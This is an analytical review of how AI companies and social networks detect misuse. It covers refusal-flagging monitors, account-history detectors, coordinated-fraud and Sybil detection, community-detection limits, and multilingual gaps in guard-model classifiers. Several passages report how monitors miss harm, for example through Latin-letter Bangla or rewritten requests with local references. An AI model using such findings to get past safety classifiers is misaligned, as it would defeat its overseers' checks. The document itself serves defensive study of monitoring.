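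In some of the benchmark's transcripts, the agent refuses as soon as the user asks for something harmful. Monitors based on most of the models tested still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. But a company looking for people who intend harm might well want to know about a refused request, since the user could try again elsewhere.

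### When the harm is not in the text

Even a perfect reader would miss some misuse, because the same text can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Suppose a landlord asks for a firm letter telling a tenant that she has two weeks to leave. If she owes months of rent and the law allows it, this is ordinary business. But the same letter is intimidation if she owes nothing and has just reported him for the damp in her flat. A love message can be part of a happy relationship, or it can go to a pensioner whose savings the sender wants. A page listing someone's workplace, car and usual gym hours might help a lawyer deliver court papers or help a violent former partner find her.

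A detector given only the text must give identical texts the same score, so if an abusive eviction letter and a legitimate one have the same wording, it flags both or neither. For such requests, recall equals the false positive rate, and precision equals the base rate however good the detector is. If one in 1,000 of these letters is abusive (an invented figure), about one in every 1,000 flagged letters that reviewers open will be abusive, the same as if they picked letters at random. Human reviewers who have only the text can't tell the letters apart either.

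Real conversations usually contain more than the finished letter. The landlord may mention the complaint about the damp, or ask how to frighten his tenant without breaking the law. Such remarks can help a detector, but an abuser who knows what he wants need not explain himself, and in a case like the deceptive dating apps even the operators' instructions looked ordinary. The Gemini probe had a milder form of this problem. It flagged harmless questions about security nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts, because they resemble attacks. A classifier for abusive letters would have the same trouble with honest letters about rent and bills.

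Companies can sometimes supply the missing context by checking who is asking. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic gives qualifying security professionals more advanced cyber capabilities and fewer blocks, so it may answer a vetted researcher and refuse a stranger who sends the same request. In the search for biological misuse, Anthropic could set aside most of the 1,197 flagged transcripts because it knew that its own staff or its testers had written them. Checking the sender helps less with the landlord's letter, because whether it is abusive depends largely on the tenant, who isn't the AI company's customer.

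### Keeping a record of each account

An account's other conversations also provide context, and the company may already have them. The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, August 2026) records what each user has obtained over time. It starts from a list of components that experts consider necessary for particular attacks, such as a template for a phishing email. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0).

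Magnet then combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays on the user's record once it has appeared in any session. For an attack with four components, a session marked 1000 followed by one marked 0010 gives a record of 1010, or two of the four components. Magnet flags the account when the record covers a chosen fraction of any attack's components. Unlike a single suspicion score, the record shows a reviewer which components the user has collected. The record also doesn't depend on users' stated purposes, which they can easily make up.

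Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmful scenarios concerned phishing or an improvised incendiary weapon, while the harmless ones came from public chatbot conversations and failed attempts to generate attacks. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful scenarios. A second, which gathered the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, caught 72.0%. The third, Magnet, caught 75.0%.

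The paper doesn't give false positive rates, but they can be worked out. It reports precision for the other two detectors (96.2% and 94.5%) and, for Magnet, an F1 score of 84.0%. F1 is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), where *p* is precision and *r* is recall, so Magnet's precision was about 95%. All the published percentages fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. On that assumption, the detectors did as follows:

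| Detector | Harmful scenarios caught | False alarms | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 1.8% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 3.6% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps, since the two detectors that did so each caught at least 46 more harmful scenarios than the one that didn't. The evidence for Magnet's design is much weaker, because it caught only five more scenarios than the detector with a simpler history.

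False alarms would be a serious problem. If 100 of a million accounts were misusing the model (another invented figure), Magnet would flag 75 of them along with about 36,000 innocent ones, a precision of 0.2%. The false alarm rate might also rise over time, because components never leave the record. A web developer who builds login pages one month and sends automated emails the next may gradually collect most of what a phishing attack requires. A company could let old entries expire, but then it would lose track of a patient attacker.

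Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. They also assume that each attacker uses a single account, but this limit matters less here than it would for a coordinated campaign, because many small operations probably do use just one. A more important limit for personal harms is that Magnet discards repetition. This makes it resistant to clutter, but it also means that a stalker's repeated requests would add nothing to the record after the first. Anthropic's account summaries could show those requests together.

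## What does fraud research say about finding small groups?

Watching one account at a time can't expose a group whose members each look ordinary. Social networks have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have, mainly because people sell fake followers and "Likes". Researchers at these networks have published unusually exact descriptions of their detectors, and in some cases proofs of what a type of detector can miss.

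### Accounts that act in step

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook built to find fraudulent Likes on its Pages. The detector uses only who Liked which Pages and when. It treats a group as suspicious if at least *n* users Liked the same *m* Pages and their Likes for each Page fall within one short window of time. In practice, a user who matches on most of the Pages also counts. Facebook kept its real settings secret, but the paper illustrates the rule with 20 users, 5 Pages and a window of one week.

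The rule takes advantage of sellers' need to use the same accounts for one customer after another. A customer wants many Likes, each account can Like a Page only once, and accounts are hard to get. Honest users rarely Like so many of the same Pages at the same times.

CopyCatch starts from a randomly chosen Like, finds the users who Liked that Page at around the same time, and checks what else they have in common. It then adjusts the Pages and time windows to include as many matching users as possible. Beutel and colleagues tested this by planting 20 attacks in an artificial network with 410 million Likes, with the threshold set to 50 users and 25 Pages. Attacks of exactly that size were hard to spot, but a single run caught nearly all the attackers in the larger ones, with no false positives.

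Random starts probably explain part of the difference. Fifty users who each Like 25 Pages produce 1,250 Likes, while 1,000 users who each Like 500 Pages produce 500,000. The larger attack has 20 times as many users but 400 times as many Likes. Each run had 5,000 starting points, so on average about six would land inside the larger attack, but the chance that even one landed inside the smaller attack was about 1.5%. The true odds are better, because an honest Like of the same Page at the same time can also lead to the attack. Repeated runs improve the odds further, but they can't find a group below the minimum size, because it doesn't meet the definition.

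Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and confirmed that all 22 came from deceit, most often through malicious browser extensions. This is excellent precision, but it does not show how many smaller groups there were.

Facebook's next system, SynchroTrap, compares accounts in pairs (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*). It records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the IP address the action came from or the Page it concerned. Two actions match if they have the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions they took. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and each set of linked accounts becomes a cluster.

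In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts, with a precision of at least 99%. In the three uses where Facebook could compare SynchroTrap with older methods, those methods had missed at least 70% of the accounts it found.

The similarity measure compares pairs of accounts, so it doesn't require a large group. Facebook's staff added a minimum cluster size afterwards to reduce false positives. They set it at 200 accounts because almost everyone in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious.

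A rough calculation shows why pairs are unreliable. Facebook had about 600 million daily users at the time, which makes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs. If two unconnected users had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching (an invented figure), about 180 million pairs would match by coincidence. But the expected number of trios in which all three users match one another would be only about 0.04. Coincidence alone would justify a minimum group size of three or four accounts. Facebook needed a much higher minimum, presumably because real users aren't independent. Colleagues share an office connection, and fans of a band all follow it on the day it joins. The hard part is telling these small groups of honest users apart from small groups of fraudsters.

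In FRAUDAR, by contrast, the preference for large groups is part of the score. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, treat reviews or follows as links between users and objects, and look for the set of users and objects with the highest suspicion per member. In the simplest version, the score is the number of links inside the set divided by the number of users and objects in it. The paper lists the properties that a good score should have, and one of them is that the larger of two equally dense groups must be more suspicious. The effect can be strong, as these invented groups show:

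| Group | Share of possible links present | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users, 10 products | 100% | 100 | 5 |
| 100 users, 100 products | 20% | 2,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 users, 1,000 products | 5% | 50,000 | 25 |

FRAUDAR gives a low score to ten accounts that have all reviewed the same ten products, even though the pattern looks very strange to a person. It starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the least suspicious member, and returns the highest-scoring set it found along the way. That set's score is always at least half the highest possible. The recommended version also gives less weight to links with very popular objects, so fraudsters gain nothing by following celebrities to look normal.

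On a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The followers had made 68% of the possible follows to those accounts. Hooi and colleagues checked a sample of the followers by hand and found that 57% were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users.

FRAUDAR can find much smaller groups in a smaller and sparser network. In a TripAdvisor dataset of about 90,000 reviews, it is guaranteed to detect 50 accounts that have posted at least 2% of the possible reviews of 100 to 1,000 products, if at least half of each product's reviews are fake. The strength of this guarantee depends mainly on the densest groups elsewhere in the data, because a fraudulent group is unlikely to stand out if it is much sparser than the densest honest ones. Detectors that reduce a network to its few strongest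 patterns have a stricter limit, and Hooi and colleagues cite a proof that they necessarily miss attacks that are small enough.

Failing to detect small groups matters little for the fraud these systems were built to stop. Buyers want thousands of Likes, so a detector that limits how many any group can add unnoticed has largely solved the problem. Beutel and colleagues present their rule partly as a rate limit on groups. But a threatening letter can harm its recipient even if no others are sent, so a cap on volume doesn't protect that person.

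### Fake accounts and their links to real people

Research on Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities, offers another kind of guarantee. Fake accounts can befriend one another without limit, but befriending a real user takes effort. So however many fakes there are, only a few links, called attack edges, should connect them to real users.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) uses random walks to limit how many fake accounts real users accept. A walk starts at one user and moves from friend to friend at random. In a well-connected network, the walk's position after only a few steps has almost nothing to do with where it started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. Walks that start among fake accounts can reach real users only through attack edges, the links between fake and real accounts, so few of them do. SybilLimit lets one user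 accept another if their walks overlap enough, and it limits how much any one overlap can count.

In a network of *n* honest users, SybilLimit accepts at most on the order of log *n* fakes per attack edge. In a test with a million honest users, it accepted about 10 per attack edge, while the team's previous method accepted nearly 2,000. The guarantee holds for any number of fakes, provided there are not too many attack edges (up to about 100,000 in the test). It also assumes that the network of honest users mixes quickly. Yu and colleagues supported this assumption with data from three real networks, where random walks of 10 to 15 steps were enough, though they first removed people with fewer than five links.

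The bound limits how many fake accounts are accepted in total, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will be found. Someone with three links to real users could still have around 30 fake accounts accepted. That is a very good result for a voting system with a million members, but even 10 fake accounts are enough to harass one person.

Yu and colleagues prove that every method based only on mixing time must accept at least some constant number of fakes per attack edge, so a better algorithm of the same type can't bring this number to zero. They attach a small cluster of fakes to each of several real users and show that the enlarged network still mixes about as quickly as an ordinary one. The walks therefore can't distinguish the fakes from, for example, a new user's family. The proof covers only the pattern of links, so the limit doesn't apply to methods that use other evidence,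 such as content, timing or payment details.

SybilRank, introduced by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, ranks accounts for human review instead of classifying each one as real or fake. It starts by giving a share of "trust" to each of a set of accounts known to be real. At each step, every account passes its trust on to its friends in equal parts. After a number of steps proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts, SybilRank stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and puts the lowest results at the top of the reviewers' list. It has to stop early because with enough steps trust would spread evenly across all friendships, including fake ones.

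Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, tested SybilRank, which ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported, so reviewers could find 18 times as many fakes in the same time. This is a strong case for ranking, although an account can deserve a report without being fake. SybilRank's designers say it is meant for large attacks, in which each fake is made with little effort and so can't befriend many real people. A carefully maintained fake with real friends would look much less suspicious, and SybilRank isn't designed to find a real person who harasses a neighbour from his own account.

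### When a community is too small to separate

Investigators can also divide a whole network into communities and then inspect each one. A common way to do this is to maximize modularity, which measures how many more links fall inside the communities than chance would predict. For a network with *L* links, it is

*Q* = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²],

where the sum runs over the communities, *l* is the number of links inside a community, and *d* is the total number of link ends that its members have.

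Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, show that this measure can merge obviously separate groups. Suppose two groups each have *l* internal links, one link to each other, and one link to the rest of the network, so *d* = 2*l* + 2 for both. Merging them makes the link between them internal, which adds 1/*L* to *Q*, but it also increases the chance term by (2*l* + 2)²/2*L*². Merging therefore raises *Q* when (*l* + 1)² < *L*/2, or roughly when *l* is below √(*L*/2).

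In a network with a billion links, √(*L*/2) is about 22,400. Suppose a single friendship connects two groups of 200 people, and everyone within each group knows everyone else. Each group has 19,900 internal links, so maximizing modularity would merge them. A community the method reports may also contain several smaller ones if it has fewer than √(2*L*) internal links, about 44,700 here. These figures are for groups with as few outside links as possible. Groups with more links to each other can be merged at much larger sizes, in the extreme case with up to a quarter of all the links in the network.

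This happens because modularity measures each link against the whole network. As the network grows, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups falls far below one, so a single real link counts as strong evidence that they belong together. The method could therefore merge two groups next year that it separates today, just because millions of unrelated people had joined the network.

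Fortunato and Barthélemy show the effect with a small example, a ring of 30 groups of five in which everyone is linked within each group and one link joins each pair of neighbouring groups. The correct division has a modularity of 0.876, but merging the groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. An earlier analysis of Amazon's product recommendations, a network with about 2.5 million links, had found 1,684 communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimate that over 95% of them were small enough to need further checking.

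Adjusting the measure doesn't fully solve this. Some versions have a setting that favours smaller or larger communities, but Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that a low setting merges small groups and a high setting splits large ones. If a network contains both, there may be no setting that identifies them all correctly, even when other methods find them easily. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports more positive results from giving some links more weight than others. Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest dividing each community again on its own, though they consider this useful but not safe. They also call for definitions of a community that depend only on its surroundings.

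The limit doesn't apply to groups with no links between them, since merging them never raises *Q*. It also doesn't apply to methods that don't score a division of the whole network. CopyCatch searches outward from one Like and SynchroTrap compares pairs, so neither misses a group because the network has grown, although both have minimum group sizes. Clio isn't subject to the limit either, because it groups conversations with k-means.

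### Searches that do find rare cases

Some other detectors have found very small targets in very large datasets. They compare each event with what is normal for its surroundings, so an event doesn't need to be large in absolute terms to stand out.

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for emails that trick a particular employee into entering a password on a fake site. They had about 370 million emails, sent over nearly four years at an organization with thousands of employees, and only 19 known attacks, or about one per 20 million emails. Nineteen examples are far too few to train an ordinary classifier.

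Instead, they chose a few features for which it was clear whether high or low values were more suspicious. For example, a link is more suspicious if few employees have ever visited the site, and if the first visit was very recent. The detector scores each event by counting how many other events are no more suspicious than it on any feature. Events that are suspicious in several ways score high, while events that are unusual in only one way, or in a harmless direction, score low. Staff examine only the highest-scoring events, up to a fixed number.

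With a budget of 10 alerts a day, the detector found 17 of the 19 attacks. That budget adds up to roughly 14,000 alerts over the whole period, so fewer than one in 800 was one of these attacks. This precision is terrible by the usual standards, but checking 10 alerts a day is a small part of one person's job. A detector for a rare harm needs to rank the real cases high enough for someone to see them, and counting the attacks found within an alert budget measures this directly.

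Site-wide totals can reveal an attack when no single source looks suspicious. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) studies attackers who guess passwords from many computers, each of which makes only a few attempts. Honest users also mistype their passwords, so a few failures from one computer don't identify an attacker. But a site's total number of failures normally varies within a predictable range. Javed and Paxson modelled that range, looked for periods when the total rose significantly above it, and then worked out which of the computers active at the time seemed to be acting together.

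Researchers found dozens of distributed attacks in eight years of records from a site with several thousand users. Some lasted for months, and some targeted only that site. Detection worked here against slow activity with a local target, but the attacks were coordinated, and each had to be large enough in total to shift the site's count.

Health authorities have a related method for finding local outbreaks, the spatial scan statistic. It places circles of many sizes around many points on a map and compares the number of cases inside each circle with the number expected from the population. Suppose there are *C* cases in the country, and a circle contains *c* of them where *E* were expected. If *c* is greater than *E*, the circle's score is

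*c* ln(*c*/*E*) + (*C* − *c*) ln[(*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *E*)].

In a country with 1,000 cases of a disease, a small town might have 12 cases where 2 were expected, and the capital might have 230 where 200 were expected.

- The town scores 12 ln(12/2) + 988 ln(988/998), which is about 11.6.
- The capital scores 230 ln(230/200) + 770 ln(770/800), which is about 2.7.

The town has only 10 extra cases to the capital's 30, yet it scores far higher. FRAUDAR's size rule has nearly the opposite effect.

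Searching thousands of circles will always turn up some odd-looking ones by chance, so the method has to correct for this. A computer scatters the 1,000 cases at random according to population, scans that map in the same way, and records its highest score. It does this 999 times. If only nine of the simulated maps reach the town's score of 11.6, a score that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time, even allowing for all the circles searched.

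The scan still needs a group of cases. If the town had 3 cases instead of 12, its score would be about 0.2, and nobody would investigate. The scan also needs a diagnosis and an address for each case, plus a good estimate of how many cases to expect.

### What carries over to AI companies

Banks are better placed than AI companies to use much of this research. Customers have a reason to report payments they didn't make, and the bank's investigation often confirms a loss on a particular transaction. The bank can then train a detector on these cases and test how many it would have caught. The labels are incomplete because some victims never report, but they arrive steadily and come from outside the detector. Every payment also has an amount, a time, a payer and a payee, so it is fairly easy to define what is unusual for a given customer.

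An AI company usually has neither advantage. Victims' complaints rarely reach it, and its own data is mostly free text, with no fixed form.

Detection is still possible without labels. Beutel and colleagues had no reliable record of which Likes were honest, so they defined a suspicious pattern in advance, and an AI company can do the same.

Methods for detecting accounts that act in step carry over well to AI monitoring, as Anthropic's tracing of the distillation campaigns has shown, but they are much less promising for small operations. A person's single account has no others to act in step with, and a group of three is likely to look like three colleagues in an office. Sybil defence carries over worst of all, since chatbot customers don't normally befriend one another. A company could connect accounts that share a card or a device, but such links are quite different from friendships, and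 the proofs about mixing time would not apply.

Ranking under an alert budget is the most useful idea for finding small operations, because a single event can reach the top of the list. But ranking needs features that clearly make one event more suspicious than another, such as a link to a never-visited website rather than a familiar one. Few features of a conversation about an unpaid bill are that clear. The budget also has to grow with the number of users. If the organization Ho and colleagues studied had 5,000 employees, the same rate of alerts for 100 million users would be 200,000 a day. The method suits a setting where someone watches a few thousand people and knows what is normal for them. A business customer whose own staff handle the flags is closer to that setting than a central team at an AI company is.

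Scan statistics would suit local targets if the company knew where the targets were. An account's IP address or billing details may show roughly where the user is, but that helps only if the user and the victims live in the same area. The town named in a fake letter would be better evidence, but the company would have to extract it from the text and know how many letters about water bills to expect for a town of that size. Twelve such letters where two were expected would justify a closer look, though the cause could be either a fraudster or a recent price rise by the local water company.

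## Are some languages and places monitored less well?

A company can notice that twelve letters about water bills is a lot for one town only if its detector can process the language of the letters and someone on its staff thinks the town is worth checking. Either condition can fail on its own. A detector may miss more misuse in some languages because its developers trained it on few examples in those languages. A company may also assign so few people to a country that nobody acts on misuse there, even if a detector or an employee has found it.

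### How an average hides a weak language

Suppose 99% of harmful traffic is in languages where a classifier catches 95% of it, and the other 1% is in a language where the classifier catches only 40%. Overall recall is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 94.5%. Misuse in the second group is twelve times as likely to go undetected (60% against 5%), but this lowers overall recall by only about half a percentage point.

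An audit of overall recall would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 harmful conversations would include about ten in the weak language, and chance alone could move the overall result by more than a point in either direction. A team focused on the average also has little reason to fix the gap. Raising recall in the weak language from 40% to 95% adds 0.55 points to overall recall, while raising it in all the others from 95% to 96% adds 0.99.

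Separate figures for each language solve this only if the samples are large enough. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a detector with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst measured rates still differed by about 9 percentage points on average. A tester needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points.

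### Tests across languages

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available detectors in eleven languages. In each language, the detectors had to flag about 140 statements of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. They also had to pass several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Three of the detectors were guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The two larger ones did as follows:

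| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
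| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

In the other four languages (Dutch, French, Italian and Portuguese), Qwen3Guard missed 10–12% and PolyGuard 1–5%.

Both models flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, the language in which they missed the most hate. An auditor who counted only false alarms would therefore conclude that the models worked best for Hindi speakers. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except Hindi.

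A larger model mostly helped in languages where detection was already better. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Individual native speakers could judge the statements, reaching a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

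The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. The statements are not translations of one another, so some languages may have had harder ones, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston also run or advise a company that develops harm detectors, though they didn't test its products. But the eleven languages don't include any with very little training text, where detectors might do even worse.

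A much smaller test in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) did include such a language. A Qwen guard model's labels matched human labels for all 50 Korean cases, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu cases, and 70% of the Swahili cases. With 50 cases, the true Swahili figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The human annotators read machine translations into Korean, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement.

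A company that checks only what it flagged can easily overlook how much harmful content it failed to flag. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that on two multilingual test sets, about 95% of what Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged was harmful (precision), but the model flagged only 58% of the harmful content in one set and 29% in the other (recall).

### The same request in other letters

Many people write their language in more than one way. Bangla speakers, for example, use the Bangla script, spell Bangla words in Latin letters, or mix Bangla with English, Hindi or Urdu. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the detection of unsafe prompts by presenting 2,049 prompts in all three forms. The table below gives the share of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

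| System | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (one of the six) | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of the six) | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

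The requests are the same in every column, so the increases for Latin letters come from how the requests are written. The test has no English column, so it can't show how much higher the miss rates are in Bangla than in English. The high miss rates in the first column partly depend on what counts as unsafe, because 314 of the "unsafe" prompts are insulting or discriminatory but don't ask for harmful help. Software produced the mixed and Latin versions, and people may write differently.

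BanglaShield, the detector that Kabir and colleagues trained for this purpose, suggests that the problem can be fixed with little computing power once someone has suitable data. It has 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Gemma's 31 billion. But its scores probably overstate how well it works. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 are product complaints that the team turned into customer-service requests with templates, and the training data contains many more of the same kind. A detector could do well partly by recognizing the templates.

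IndicGuard shows how much results depend on who sets the test. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a minimal gap between English and Indian languages on its developers' own data, with an average F1 score of 0.88. On Kabir and colleagues' prompts, IndicGuard missed 30% of those in Bangla script and 63% of those in Latin letters.

Mixing languages had a small effect in the Bangla test but a larger one in an earlier test. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 2's F1 score fell from about 78% on a set of English requests to 66% on mixed-language versions. All the other detectors except Llama Guard 3 also did considerably worse on the mixed versions.

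Local references may matter as much as the language itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, used AI regulations and policy documents from 13 jurisdictions to generate requests that broke their rules, then rewrote the requests to refer to local institutions and sound professional. PolyGuard caught 67% of the plain requests but only 21% of the rewritten ones, and Qwen3Guard 8B's rate fell from 44% to 4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the relevant rule with each request, fell only from 94% to 72%. These figures pool all the languages, including English. The rewriting added both local detail and an innocent-looking purpose, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from each.

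### Have newer models closed the gap?

The strongest general models now behave much more evenly across languages than older ones did. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests in several languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, its original 2024 study found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a rerun in ten languages with 13 newer models. These models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had virtually no gap, while Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a gap of 17 percentage points.

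*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

General language ability is improving too. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for low-resource languages, which have little training text, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. But progress is uneven across models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models on low-resource African and South American languages, and only Gemini 3 Flash remained clearly usable, with a score of 75.4. The next-best model scored 43.7.

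These tests measure answers and translations, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. If a model refuses equally often in Swahili and English, it can probably recognize harm in both, which should make it a better basis for a classifier. But a model may give few harmful answers because it doesn't understand the question. Kabir and colleagues suspected this was true of Command A+, which labelled 88% of the unsafe Bangla prompts in Latin letters as safe but rarely helped with the harmful ones. It responded suitably to 71% of the merely offensive prompts in Bangla script, but to fewer than half of them in Latin letters.

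Cost also limits how much the best models can help, and the small guard models that are cheap enough to run on every conversation still have large gaps. Activation probes are also cheap and might benefit from a large model's language ability, but the probe results described earlier were not broken down by language.

### Facebook's slow response in Honduras and Azerbaijan

A company can also neglect a country even when it understands the language well. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found thousands of fake accounts supporting the president of Honduras, a Spanish-speaking country. She told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, which returned immediately afterwards (*Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). In Azerbaijan, where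 officials also used fake engagement, removal took 14 months, according to a Guardian figure cited in The Verge Today.

This was a large operation with a local target, and detection wasn't the main obstacle. Zhang's job was to stop fake engagement, which was mostly commercial spam, and she looked for political networks in her spare time. She briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity. She told the committee that everyone agreed the situation was terrible, but they didn't agree that it deserved priority. She described the network's activity as a "minuscule fraction" of the total on a platform with two or three billion users.

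Politics may also have slowed Facebook down. Zhang testified that fake accounts were often easier to remove when they had no direct link to a political leader, and that the staff who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with governments.

Ortutay's *Facebook whistleblower* (2021) reports that Sophie Zhang set out her findings in a 7,800-word memo on her last day at Facebook, which fired her in 2020. The Guardian later investigated cases in 25 countries. It concluded that Facebook put first the cases that attracted international media attention or affected the United States and its adversaries, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes—for years* (2021). These priorities explain Facebook's uneven response better than a country's size or language does. The summary in MediaWell's *the Facebook loophole that lets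 world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* says Facebook acted quickly in Taiwan and Poland but slowly or not at all in Mexico, which has far more people than either.

### How Facebook divided its spending

Internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, another former employee, show that 84% of Facebook's effort against misinformation in 2020 went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world* reports that the United States had less than 10% of daily users. Facebook therefore devoted at least 47 times as much of this effort per daily user there as elsewhere.

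That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in protection, because a detector for English costs about the same to build however many people it serves and also works on English posts from other countries. The figures cover only misinformation. Facebook replied that it had dedicated teams for countries at heightened risk of conflict and violence, and native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages.

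Spending also determined which languages had detectors. A June 2020 audit found that Facebook had no algorithm to flag hate speech in Ethiopia's two biggest local languages. According to one document, it also had none for Hindi or Bengali, although Facebook said it had introduced hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020.

Facebook invested heavily in Myanmar after a United Nations report linked the company to an alleged genocide. In 2019 it expanded its list of local slurs and caught thousands of them. A former employee told the Washington Post that there was less incentive to work on lower-profile countries, and that many of the measures used in Myanmar never reached them. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Facebook had by then begun to identify "at-risk countries", where falling social cohesion made incitement more dangerous. This could direct help to a small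 country before a scandal, provided Facebook had identified it as at risk.

User complaints could have made up for some of the missing detectors, but they were also harder to make in neglected languages. The Next Billion Network, a group of civil society organizations, found that a lack of translations discouraged people from reporting. News India Times reports that Facebook hadn't translated its rules into Urdu and instead flipped the English version to read from right to left.

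### Do AI companies repeat this pattern?

AI companies start with an advantage because one language model can read many languages, while Facebook built separate classifiers for some of them. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages, and PolyGuard's training covered 17, including Arabic and Hindi, but a list of supported languages is weak evidence of good detection. When Anthropic compared its ordinary classifiers with Clio, it found that the classifiers often missed translated sexual content.

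Facebook's history is a poor guide to how AI companies divide their staff today, and the tests above don't cover the internal classifiers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run on their own traffic. To judge how well these companies monitor each language and country, outsiders would need the share of misuse the classifiers catch in each language (with sample sizes), the number of reviewers and investigators who work in each language, and the number of accounts banned in each country. The number of bans is ambiguous without the other figures, because a low number may mean little misuse or little effort to find it. AI companies have found operations in Bangladesh and Kenya, so they don't ignore such countries entirely, but outsiders can't tell from a few discoveries what share of misuse the companies catch.

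### Small communities within a well-covered language

Language can make a diaspora harder to monitor, even in a country that a company monitors closely. Bangladeshi families in London may write to one another in Bangla with Latin letters, the form most of the detectors above handled worst. Hiring more reviewers for Britain won't help unless some of them can read Bangla written this way.

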